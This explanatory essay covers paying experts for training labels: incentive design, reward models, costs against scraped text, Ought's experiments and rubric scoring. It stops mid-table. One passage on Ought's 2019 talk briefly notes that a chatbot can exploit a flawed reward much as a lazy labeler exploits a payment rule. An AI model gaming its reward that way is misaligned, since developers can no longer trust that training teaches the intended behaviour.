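# Expert human judgments as training data for AI, and the incentives that make them reliable

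## What expert judgments are and why their quality depends on incentives

Expert judgments are answers, comparisons, grades, corrections and forecasts that AI developers collect from people with relevant skill to train or test a model. Examples include a doctor marking a chatbot's advice as dangerous, a lawyer correcting a contract clause that a model drafted badly, and a forecaster putting the chance of a ceasefire at 30%. Language models learn mostly from a different kind of data, which is text that people wrote for other purposes and developers copied in bulk from the internet.

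Buying such judgments is now a sizeable business. About 30,000 professionals a week work through Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. In medicine, 260 physicians helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT Health, and many of them had also worked on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle realistic medical tasks, according to Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*.

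The Chinese article follows a former journalist who joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people there wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. According to the article, a model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to supply one.

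### From a click to a model's weights

Suppose a developer has 2,000 answers that its chatbot wrote about drug interactions, and hires pharmacists to label each one safe or unsafe. Of these answers, 400 (20%) are actually unsafe. A careful judgment takes ten minutes, costs $10 at $60 an hour, and is right 90% of the time. Labeling the whole batch carefully takes 333 hours and costs $20,000.

One of the 2,000 concerns a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, who asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot wrongly answered that ordinary doses are fine, when combining the two drugs raises the risk of bleeding. The pharmacist's judgment then goes through these steps.

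1. The pharmacist reads the question and the answer, checks a reference work and clicks "unsafe". The developer's software stores the question, the answer and the label together.
2. The developer uses all 2,000 records to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how a person would score an output. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a number. Where the number disagrees with the pharmacist's label, the training process nudges the reward model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it that determine what it returns.
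3. The chatbot writes new answers to new questions, and the reward model scores them. No pharmacist reads these.
4. The training process changes the chatbot's own weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times.

Steps 3 and 4 are reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives scores for them, and the training process adjusts it to score higher. The training signal is whatever determines which outputs that process makes more likely, which here is the reward model's score. If the pharmacist had written out a correct answer, the developer could have trained the chatbot to reproduce answers like it, without a reward model. Such further training on a smaller, chosen dataset is called fine-tuning. When the expert instead picks the better of two answers, developers can either build a reward model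 from the choices or use them to update the chatbot directly, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs*.

A $10 click is worth buying because the reward model applies the pharmacist's opinion to answers the pharmacist never saw. It also applies the pharmacist's mistakes to those answers. One wrong click among 2,000 will probably have little effect, but a consistent pattern of wrong clicks will matter because training picks up consistent patterns.

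### Three causes of a bad label

An expert's label can be wrong because the expert does not know, does not try, or does not say what they think, and the record looks the same in each case. A pharmacist who labels the ibuprofen answer "safe" may not know about the interaction, or may know about it but have clicked without reading. The pharmacist may also have read the answer, judged it unsafe, and said "safe" anyway, perhaps because the other reviewers rarely flag anything and disagreement invites awkward questions.

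Liu and colleagues explain poor labels without assuming bad intent. They name lack of expertise and exhaustion as common causes, and expect that without monitoring people will drift towards random answers to save effort. They also discuss work by Hao and Duan in which annotators deliberately misreport to pull the developer's overall result towards their own interests. It is hard to establish how much each cause contributes in practice. Liu and colleagues note that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets of human preferences, but that figure combines the causes and may also include some honest disagreement, since two competent people can prefer different answers.

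The distinction matters because pay affects the three causes differently. It can make effort worthwhile and remove the reason to misreport, but it does much less about ignorance. A higher rate may attract better pharmacists, and pay that depends on accuracy gives them a reason to open the reference work, but no bonus will teach them a fact during a ten-minute task. To reduce errors from ignorance, the buyer needs better recruitment, better reference material, or a "don't know" button. If the buyer pays only for definite labels, however, experts will guess instead of pressing the button.

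### What the buyer cannot see

Economists call this difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal (the developer) pays an agent (the pharmacist) who wants somewhat different things, and the principal sees the result but not the work. Here the developer wants careful labels, but the pharmacist has to do the extra work that care requires. A "safe" that took ten minutes of checking looks the same to the developer as one that took half a second.

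Liu and colleagues turn this into a simple model. An annotator labels a share η of the items carefully and the rest at random. The company would like to pay for η but sees only the labels. It can't infer η from the finished chatbot either, because the chatbot is trained on everyone's labels together, and often on AI-generated data as well. The company could hire a senior expert to recheck a sample. But on three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an idealised checker would need 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell good work from bad with reasonable confidence. A company that can afford that much checking could have hired the checkers to do the labelling instead, but their labels would need checking too.

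The annotator who tosses a coin is right half the time. The pharmacist can be right 80% of the time with no effort by always clicking "safe", since 80% of the answers are safe. The table compares this strategy with careful review, assuming that the careful pharmacist is 90% accurate on both safe and unsafe answers.

| | Careful work | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1,800 of 2,000 | 1,600 of 2,000 |
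| Unsafe answers caught | 360 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 160 of 1,600 | 0 of 1,600 |
| Expert's time | 333 hours | practically none |
| Cost of that time to the expert | $20,000 | $0 |

If a pharmacist clicks "safe" on all 2,000 items, the batch is worthless as training data, because identical labels give a reward model no basis for scoring one answer above another. Yet the batch is only ten points less accurate than a careful one. A pharmacist who works carefully on half the items and clicks "safe" on the rest scores 85%, which few buyers would find alarming.

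A flat fee does nothing about this. At $10 a label, a careful pharmacist who spends ten minutes earns the same as a lazy one who just clicks. Plenty of pharmacists would do the work properly anyway, out of professional pride or concern for patients, but the payment gives them no reason to.

A payment scheme is incentive-compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best choice, given the scheme's assumptions. Where judgments take work, the scheme must also make the work worth doing. If the developer pays a bonus of *b* dollars for each correct label and nothing for a wrong one, careful work earns 0.9*b* on average, minus $10 for the time it takes, while always clicking "safe" earns 0.8*b*. Careful work pays better only if 0.1*b* is more than $10, so the bonus has to exceed $100, ten times the cost of the work. Honesty is easier to secure, because 360 of the 520 answers that a careful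 pharmacist would flag, or 69%, really are unsafe. A pharmacist who has checked an answer and concluded that it is unsafe therefore does best by saying so.

That scheme assumes that the pharmacist cares about money and time and has no competing motive, such as a wish to please a supervisor. It also assumes that the developer can tell which labels are correct. The second assumption is a problem because a developer that already knew the correct labels would not need the pharmacist.

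### Ought and the slow judgment

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, met this problem well before the current market existed. Ought, a small non-profit lab, wanted to use machine learning to help with questions that take people real thought, but the training data was hard to collect. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* estimated that a single label could take five hours of research and deliberation. It proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow judgments from the quick ones.

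*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of about 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people. Some judgments were on estimation puzzles, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others were on whether a politician's statement was true. For each puzzle, people answered within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer over the next 60 seconds and again over the 180 seconds after that. For the political statements, they had more time and could use a search engine.

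The results disappointed the researchers. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, and they could hardly distinguish differences between people from noise. On the puzzles, their best method had a mean squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always predicting 50%, and it used neither the identity of the person answering nor the text of the question. When they withheld 97% of the slow judgments from training, the same method's error rose only to 0.114. This is weak evidence that quick judgments can replace most slow ones in training, because the fast and slow answers were so alike that the slow ones added little information.

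A footnote in the same report describes a pilot on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which the team found it hard to design pay that produced good-faith effort. Workers might enter 50% for everything, much as a labeler might always click "safe". Rewarding accuracy would discourage that, but it would also tempt people to look up answers they were supposed to estimate. For the main experiment, the team recruited unpaid volunteers who wanted to improve their own judgment.

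Ought then took up incentives in its 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, which proposed finding experts who could solve a problem and then creating robust incentives for them to solve it. The talk treated both human experts and AI systems as agents that act only to maximize a score, which is money for a person and the reward signal in training for a model. On this view, a payment rule that a lazy pharmacist can exploit is the same kind of mistake as a reward that a chatbot can exploit.

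By November 2020, Ought had a product plan for Elicit, then a tool in which forecasters broke a question into parts, attached probabilities and wrote down their reasons. *Judgmental forecasting today* described how Elicit would learn by imitating those steps, suggesting larger and larger pieces of the reasoning for the user to accept or reject. Ought argued for recording the steps because machine learning works best by imitation, which needs a lot of data, or by reinforcement learning, which needs fast feedback, and hard qualitative questions provide neither. A forecast about the next decade produces only one outcome, after ten years, but the reasoning behind it can be recorded immediately. Ought conceded that imitation alone would probably not take a model far beyond human ability.

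The forecasting plan changed. By March 2022 Elicit was automating literature reviews, partly because researchers most wanted help there, as Ought explained in *What Elicit looks like* (2022). Ought had also found its earlier experiments hard to interpret. In a question-and-answer session that August, its staff said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism, so they could not tell which had caused an experiment to fail. In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, transferred most of its staff there, and expected to do very little itself for some years. Elicit now sells literature search, research reports and systematic reviews, and claims on its website to have more than 5 million researchers as users. Part of the original idea remains in the product. Mohanty and Annamalai (2026), in *AI-powered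 research is now multiplayer*, still want to capture how expert researchers reach an answer, but as workflows that colleagues can reuse.

People continued to argue for supervising reasoning steps after the forecasting tool ended. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argued that this kind of supervision helps where outcomes are unavailable and makes outcomes harder to game, but acknowledged that outcome-based training has mostly won in the history of machine learning. OpenAI later found that, in mathematics, a reward model trained on individual reasoning steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but said it did not know how broadly the result would apply to other fields. Mathematics is well suited to this method because a competent person can usually tell whether a step is valid.

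### Answers that can be checked now, later or never

Ought's 2019 talk contrasted tasks that anyone can check immediately, such as judging who won a game of Go, with questions whose outcomes take years to appear and work that the asker is not competent to assess. These differences also determine which payment schemes a buyer of expert judgments can use.

Sometimes the developer can check an expert's judgment now. If senior pharmacists have already settled 100 of the 2,000 drug answers, the developer can mix those 100 in with the rest and pay each pharmacist it hires according to how well they judge them.

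Some expert judgments can only be checked later. For example, a pharmacist might estimate the probability that the regulator will add a warning about a particular pair of drugs within a year. After that year, anyone can check whether it did, and the developer can make the pharmacist's payment depend on the outcome.

Some expert judgments are never checked against an outcome. No future event will settle whether an answer struck the right balance between warning a patient and frightening them. Many ordinary safe-or-unsafe labels also go unchecked, because checking one properly costs as much as buying it did. In these cases, the developer can only compare a pharmacist's judgment with what other people said about the same question, or with what the same pharmacist says when asked again.

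## When to pay for judgments and when scraped text is enough

A developer that may never be able to check the judgments it buys has good reason to ask whether it needs them. Much of what pharmacists know is already online. The warning about taking warfarin with ibuprofen appears in drug leaflets, on regulators' websites and in medical journals, all of which a developer can copy for almost nothing. Scraped text can teach a model that the two drugs are dangerous together, but it doesn't include assessments of the model's new answers, so someone still has to check those for mistakes.

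### What each source records

People mostly publish finished work. A pharmacist who writes a web page about blood thinners deletes the clumsy first draft, drops the explanation that seemed too technical, and rarely adds "I am about 85% sure of this". A model trained on the page gets none of that. In *A Stargate for Data*, DePue uses the phrase "dark matter of the internet" for unpublished knowledge that exists only inside organizations or in someone's head, and observes that AI systems usually do worst where web coverage is thin. Programmers' public repositories keep every revision, courts publish dissents, and some journals print the referees' reports beside the paper, but in most professions the rejected options are lost.

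A buyer of expert judgments writes the question, so they can ask for what scraped text leaves out. They also know why the expert is answering. Web authors write for their own reasons, which shape the text. A drug manufacturer's leaflet lists almost every conceivable interaction, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a model that learned caution only from leaflets would flag nearly everything. A shop that sells herbal supplements is biased toward understating interactions.

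Where a developer scrapes therefore matters, and users of some websites have already done part of the sorting for free. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), by a podcaster and a college student who ran their own training experiments, describes OpenWebText, a 2019 dataset containing only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted often enough. An upvote is a human judgment that takes little effort, but people upvote what they enjoy, so a quick, confident, funny answer can easily beat a slower, correct one. Peer review filters out more errors but tends to favor novel results. Forecasting sites score users on how accurate their probabilities turn out to be, which comes closest to what a buyer of judgments would ask for, but these sites are tiny compared with the rest of the web.

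| | Scraped text | Bought judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Trillions of words | Usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of items |
| Cost per item | A tiny fraction of a cent per word | $10 for a pharmacist's label, far more for complex work |
| Coverage | Whatever people chose to publish | Whatever the buyer asks about |
| Typical errors | Outdated, copied, promotional or AI-written pages | Ignorance, carelessness and misreporting |
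| Legal standing | Disputed where copyright applies | The contract can transfer the rights |
| Author's purpose | To inform, sell, amuse or argue | To satisfy the buyer, or at least to get paid |

The cost of a judgment varies widely. At the $400 an hour that PYMNTS reported, ten minutes of a lawyer's time would cost about $67. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single reinforcement learning task (an instruction and an automatic grader). A few especially complex programming tasks cost $20,000.

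### What it would cost to write the training text again

Scraped text is cheap for developers because they don't pay for the labor of writing it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the replacement cost of the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Replacement cost here is what each developer would have had to pay people to write the same quantity of coherent text from scratch.

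The paper's calculation uses a writing speed and a wage that were both chosen to keep the answer low. Its imaginary writer produces 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.1 billion per trillion. At this speed, the paper itself would have taken about two hours to write, but according to a footnote it took considerably longer. A 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* $85,560. The publisher actually spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition, nearly 400 times as much.

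Even so, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training for every model they examined. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. Several datasets would have cost more than $10 billion. The cost would have exceeded 10% of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies whose revenue they looked up, and a full year's revenue for three of them.

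Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers ought to pay the people who wrote the text, and they discuss two objections. The first is that a model learns from text much as a person does, and a programmer who reads a blog post about the language Rust, uses it to speed up the company's software and gets a raise owes the blogger nothing. The second is that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train large models. Both objections are about what developers owe and don't affect the estimate.

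However, the estimate has problems. It multiplies a price by the quantity of text that developers chose when text was free, and they would use less if they had to pay. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, which might cut the bill by three quarters. They also price spam and textbooks at the same rate per word.

The training cost in the ratio is also too low, because it leaves out most of the experiments before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. If GPT-4 was similar, its ratio falls from 300 to about 30. That is still high, and allowing for thinking time and decent wages would raise it again, so no developer could have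 paid people to write all the text on the internet.

The pharmacists' judgments look very expensive by comparison. If three pharmacists judge each of the 2,000 drug answers at $10 per judgment, the developer pays $60,000 for 6,000 judgments. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, the same money would buy 28 million words, equal to more than 90 textbooks, and an academic paper would cost $11, about as much as one judgment. Buying judgments would be an absurd way to teach a model English, or even pharmacology. The $60,000 makes sense only if it buys something the textbooks lack, such as rulings on this chatbot's particular mistakes.

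### Copyright, licenses and consent

Copyright protects most web text automatically. A site owner who objects to scraping can say so in a file called robots.txt, but Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that scrapers routinely ignore these requests. American developers mostly rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, especially when the result is something new.

In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. The payment per book is 20 times what Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for a novel, but it settled piracy claims, so it is weak evidence of what a publisher would charge for permission. The ruling did not bind courts elsewhere, and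 a developer that sells its model worldwide has to consider other countries' laws.

Some owners do sell permission. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements between AI developers and The Atlantic, Vox Media, Wiley and Reddit, but note that most people whose words end up in training data still receive nothing. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by using text that is in the public domain or permissively licensed. Collections of such text already contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words, but they cover different subjects from the ordinary web, and researchers are still learning how to train useful models on them.

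Bought judgments are legally much simpler than scraped text. The pharmacist knows what the work is for, agrees to it, and can sign over the rights. The developer can also record who judged what and when, and that record may be worth almost as much as the label. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets quality standards for the data behind high-risk systems, and developers must be able to trace where the data came from. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 姚 (2026) expects the rules to take effect in 2027 and to keep non-compliant data out of medical systems. A developer would find it hard to defend using an anonymous forum post about warfarin under such rules.

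### How much public text is left

DePue puts the stock of useful public text written by humans at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The article by 姚 cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that developers will nearly exhaust the good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The two figures are roughly consistent. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Kandpal and Raffel report that training datasets were doubling every eight months. At that pace, training datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027. Some developers may already use that much, since Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

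The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025, from a sample of 65,000 English-language articles, that AI was producing about half of newly published ones. The estimate relies on detection software that makes mistakes, and new articles are a small part of the web. Still, a fresh scrape is now less attractive than an old one. The risk is "model collapse", in which errors build up as each generation of models trains on the output of the last. A developer that kept its scrapes from before 2022 can reduce this risk by mixing them into its training data. Paying for human judgments doesn't fully avoid the problem, because contractors can paste in a chatbot's answers.

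Pharmacists' labels can't replace the missing text. At $10 a label, $1 billion would buy 100 million labels, which is tiny beside 300 trillion tokens. The shortage still matters to buyers of judgments because, once developers have used up the free text, they can improve their data only by choosing better among what they have, getting access to private collections, generating text artificially, or paying people to produce more.

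### What small datasets have achieved

InstructGPT (2022) is the classic case for paying for judgments. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests and to rank models' answers, then used the results to fine-tune GPT-3. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 had learned from scraped text to continue whatever it was given, and often responded to a question with more questions. The smaller model did better because the paid data had trained it to answer, not because it had more knowledge. That data covered tens of thousands of prompts, while GPT-3's original training used hundreds of billions of tokens.

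For LIMA (2023), researchers at Meta and several universities fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, and human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, where the researchers had looked for good posts, partly by using the sites' votes. LIMA is therefore a better argument for careful scraping than for buying expert-written examples, though people often cite it as proof that a few of those are enough.

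A later project, s1 (2025), did something similar for mathematical reasoning. It chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and found that training on the whole pool was not substantially better. One of Google's Gemini models had written the worked solutions, so here too the valuable human contribution was selecting the examples.

Experts can also cover more data by writing rules for software to apply. 姚 describes a project at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, to find patients with HER-2-positive disease. Clinical specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, and software applied them in bulk. The team tested and improved the rules using 3,200 records that experts had labeled by hand, and the final model reached 93% accuracy. The article gives no figure for a model trained directly on the hand-made labels, so we can't tell how much the rules added. Still,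 this was a sensible use of expensive experts, since software did most of the classifying.

Patel and Han made the best measurement of what filtering can do. They paired the best public training method of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the best public dataset of each year, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improvements in data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the models. Hardly any of the gain from data came from paying experts to write. By 2025 the people who built these datasets were scraping the whole web instead of pages linked from Reddit, and some trained software to predict which pages would improve a model.

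Their result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power behind today's leading systems, and they suggest that small models benefit more from clean data because their capacity is so limited. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it many times, and dozens of repetitions do harm. The result still implies fairly clearly that most developers should get the filtering right before they spend much on experts.

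### How much of AI's progress comes from experts

People who have studied whether the leading developers' success depends on expert data disagree sharply. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of the big data-labeling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the cost of the compute used to train six leading models of that year. They found that the labeling cost about 3.1 times as much. By their figures, spending on labels grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while spending on compute grew by a factor of 1.3, although they say that much of the increase in label spending came from Mercor's growth from almost nothing.

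The two sides of this comparison cover different things. The revenue includes the labeling companies' margins and everything they sold, including data for experiments, tests and unreleased models. Mercor pays only about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays a report by The Information. The compute figure covers only the final training runs of six models, as Zhu and Kang state. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's final runs at about a tenth of its research compute. If that held across the industry, counting all research compute would lower Zhu and Kang's 3.1 to about 0.3.

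Zhu and Kang's two case studies have the same weakness and a second one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $500,000 on computing power to train its M1 model by reinforcement learning, using 140,000 examples. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-made example would cost $100, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 examples at the same price come to $60,000, against $360 of compute. Nobody actually paid either total. They argue that their conclusion would hold even if they were off by a factor of ten. It would not hold if the developer scraped the problems or had another model write them, because each example might then have cost only a few cents. And according to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, which is ten times the hypothetical $14 million.

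Expert data costs more than compute only on the narrowest definition of compute. DePue puts the data industry's sales at roughly $7 billion a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that sum includes the cost of serving customers.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI has improved mainly through better and more plentiful data, and that each skill takes hundreds of experts to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up grading criteria. Part of his evidence is that freely available models trail the best private ones by only about four months. Patel reasons that a competitor can copy data by recording a leading model's answers but cannot copy training tricks that way, so data must account for most of the improvement.

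Patel's argument is clever but proves less than Patel wants. Recorded answers carry over whatever the leading model can do, whether that ability came from experts, clever training or computing power. Competitors also learn from publications, rumors and departing staff. And "data" in Patel's essay includes solutions that a model finds by trying a problem repeatedly, which uses the developer's compute.

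The wider debate has the same ambiguity. Epoch AI notes that what researchers call "algorithmic progress" also includes better data, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data accounts for a large fraction of it. Both points are fair, and Patel and Han's experiment supports them. But better filtering of web pages also improves the data, and it can be done without hiring experts.

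Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued for this distinction in a debate with Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (Greenblatt and Patel, 2026). Greenblatt guessed that leading developers spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Greenblatt also argued that the simulated workplaces in which models now practice have improved mainly because developers know better what to build and use AI to build it. Elsewhere, Greenblatt has estimated that AI progress would slow by less than 25% if each company's spending on expert-made data stayed at about $100 million a year.

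Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. That is correct, so a small share of spending doesn't imply a small effect. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes a related case. It estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each training task over the task's lifetime, so a bad task wastes far more than its purchase price. Mechanize sells such tasks, and its estimate assumes $15 per million tokens, which looks more like a customer's price than a developer's cost. But the basic point holds even if the true figure is lower.

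However, Greenblatt was not proposing to stop buying expert data. A budget of $100 million a year buys ten million pharmacists' labels at $10 each, or between 50,000 and 500,000 training tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. The disagreement is partly because Patel is arguing about the value of all expert data, while Greenblatt is arguing about the value of the last dollar's worth. Patel's strongest claim is that nobody could have made the models of 2022 good at programming without human experts, and this could be true even if doubling today's budget would achieve little.

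They do disagree about how far skill in one field transfers to another. Greenblatt thinks a model that practices in enough varied settings learns to pick up new jobs quickly, and points out that models have improved a lot even in fields where nobody can easily grade the work. Patel doubts that a brilliant generalist could immediately run a chip factory. DePue sides with Patel and expects extra data to become more valuable as models approach competence, because a system that can do all of a job is worth far more than one that can do 99% of it. DePue credits focused data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in computer security, but Greenblatt doubts that Anthropic hired many mathematicians or security experts to label data.

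Outsiders cannot settle this because developers do not publish what they buy. The cleanest test would train the same model twice with current methods, once with expert data and once without, but nobody has published such a test at the scale that matters. The 25% is therefore a well-informed guess. It seems safest to say that some expert data is very valuable, that most of the measured gains from data came from elsewhere, and that a buyer should judge the next purchase by what it adds. A developer with $60,000 to spend on drug safety can find out what expert data adds there much more cheaply than the industry can find out overall.

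### Choosing between the four options

1. **Test first.** Before it buys any training data, the developer should find out what its chatbot gets wrong. Three pharmacists can each judge 100 of its answers for $3,000. If the chatbot mostly lacks facts, text is the remedy. If it has the facts but applies them badly, or frightens patients over trivial risks, more text probably won't help.

2. **Scrape what is public and settled.** Which drugs interact is a matter of record, and regulators publish much of it. The developer should begin with text in the public domain or under permissive licenses, and take legal advice before going beyond it.

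3. **Filter when there is plenty of text but much of it is bad.** Patient forums contain some excellent explanations of drug interactions and a great deal of nonsense. Votes and dates are free filters. If they are not enough, pharmacists can grade a few hundred pages, and the developer can train software to imitate their grades across millions more.

4. **License what exists but is private.** A hospital's records of the prescriptions that its pharmacists changed, with the reasons, would supply exactly the rejected options that public text lacks. Replacement cost is useful here as a ceiling on the price. If pharmacists could produce equally good records for $200,000, the developer should not pay the hospital $300,000. Patients' privacy may rule out the deal at any price.

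5. **Buy what nobody has written down.** This covers verdicts on the chatbot's own answers, the reasoning behind a difficult decision, and probabilities for events that have not happened yet. The developer should buy in batches and test the chatbot after each one. Suppose it answers a million questions about drug interactions a year, and the first $60,000 batch cuts the share of unsafe answers from 20% to 19%. That prevents 10,000 unsafe answers in the first year, at $6 each. If the next batch cuts the share by only a tenth of a point, each one costs $60 to prevent, and the developer may do better to spend the money on a different kind of question.

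## Choosing what to ask the experts for

A developer that pays pharmacists can ask them for more than "safe" or "unsafe". On the warfarin question, a pharmacist could write the answer the chatbot should have given, pick the better of two answers, list what a good answer must contain, check the chatbot's reasoning line by line, or estimate the probability that its answer is unsafe.

The table shows what these requests cost at $60 an hour. The ten minutes for a single careful judgment comes from the running example, and the other times are assumptions.

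| Request | Time | Number for $60,000 | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 40 minutes | 1,500 | Tasks or formats that the model hasn't learned |
| Comparison of two answers | 15 minutes | 4,000 | Qualities that are easier to recognize than define, such as tone |
| Rubric | 60 minutes | 1,000 | Long answers with several parts to check |
| Verdict on each reasoning step | 20 minutes | 3,000 | Reasoning in which one error ruins the result |
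| Probability | 10 minutes | 6,000 | Borderline cases and forecasts |

Actual times vary widely, and each task on the Mercor project took hours.

### Written answers

Suppose the pharmacist writes: "Please don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed to it. Together they make serious bleeding more likely. Acetaminophen is usually safer for a sore back, but check the dose with your pharmacist."

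The developer fine-tunes the chatbot to reproduce this text. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

`Loss = −[log P(y_1 | x) + log P(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log P(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))]`

Here `x` is the patient's question, `y_1` to `y_T` are the tokens of the pharmacist's answer, and `T` is the number of tokens. Each `P` is the probability the model gives to the pharmacist's next token, given the question and the tokens before it, and `log` is the natural logarithm. If the model gives "don't" a probability of 0.2 after "Please", that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.6, it adds 0.51.

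When a model is trained on experts' written answers, every token counts equally in the loss. In a pharmacist's answer about ibuprofen, the word "don't" decides whether the patient takes it, but it is one token among dozens, and the model can also lower its loss by matching the pharmacist's polite phrasing. It may therefore learn the pharmacist's style faster than it learns pharmacology. An equally good answer in different words gets no credit, and the training data contains no examples of what to avoid. Written answers work best when the model hasn't yet learned what kind of response people want, as with GPT-3 before OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT.

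### Comparisons

Choosing between two answers is quicker than writing one. Answer A tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen, and answer B says to take it with food. The pharmacist picks A, and the developer trains a reward model on many such choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons:

`P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))`

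The symbols `r_A` and `r_B` are the scores the reward model gives to the two answers, and `exp` is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the reward model starts with 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, the formula gives a 27% chance that the pharmacist prefers A. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the pharmacist's choice. The pharmacist chose A, so the loss is 1.31, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A leads by two points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

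A comparison between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a comparison can't establish that either answer is good enough. Suppose one answer recommends taking ibuprofen with food, the other recommends a low dose, and both are dangerous for the patient. A pharmacist asked to choose between them will pick one, and the record won't show that both are dangerous. Adding a "both unsafe" button is an easy fix.

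Length and style are harder to deal with. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models trained on preferences tend to latch onto superficial features such as length and formatting. A long answer with headings looks thorough, and checking all of it takes time. Suppose pharmacists choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer then scores 0.4 points higher, and reinforcement learning will train the chatbot to write longer answers. The developer can pair answers of similar length and ask about accuracy before asking which answer is better overall.

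### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. The pharmacist writes it once for a question, and a language model can then apply it to any number of answers, marking each criterion as met or not met. A common scoring rule is:

`Score = (p_1·m_1 + p_2·m_2 + … + p_k·m_k) / M`

The rubric has `k` criteria. Criterion `j` is worth `p_j` points, and `p_j` is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. The variable `m_j` is 1 if the answer meets criterion `j` and 0 if it doesn't. `M` is the sum of the positive points, which is the most an answer can earn.

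The next table shows three answers to the warfarin question, scored by hand. The original answer says that ordinary doses are fine but tells the patient to watch for black stools. The short answer is the one the pharmacist wrote above. The long answer covers everything in dense medical language.

| Criterion | Points | Original | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
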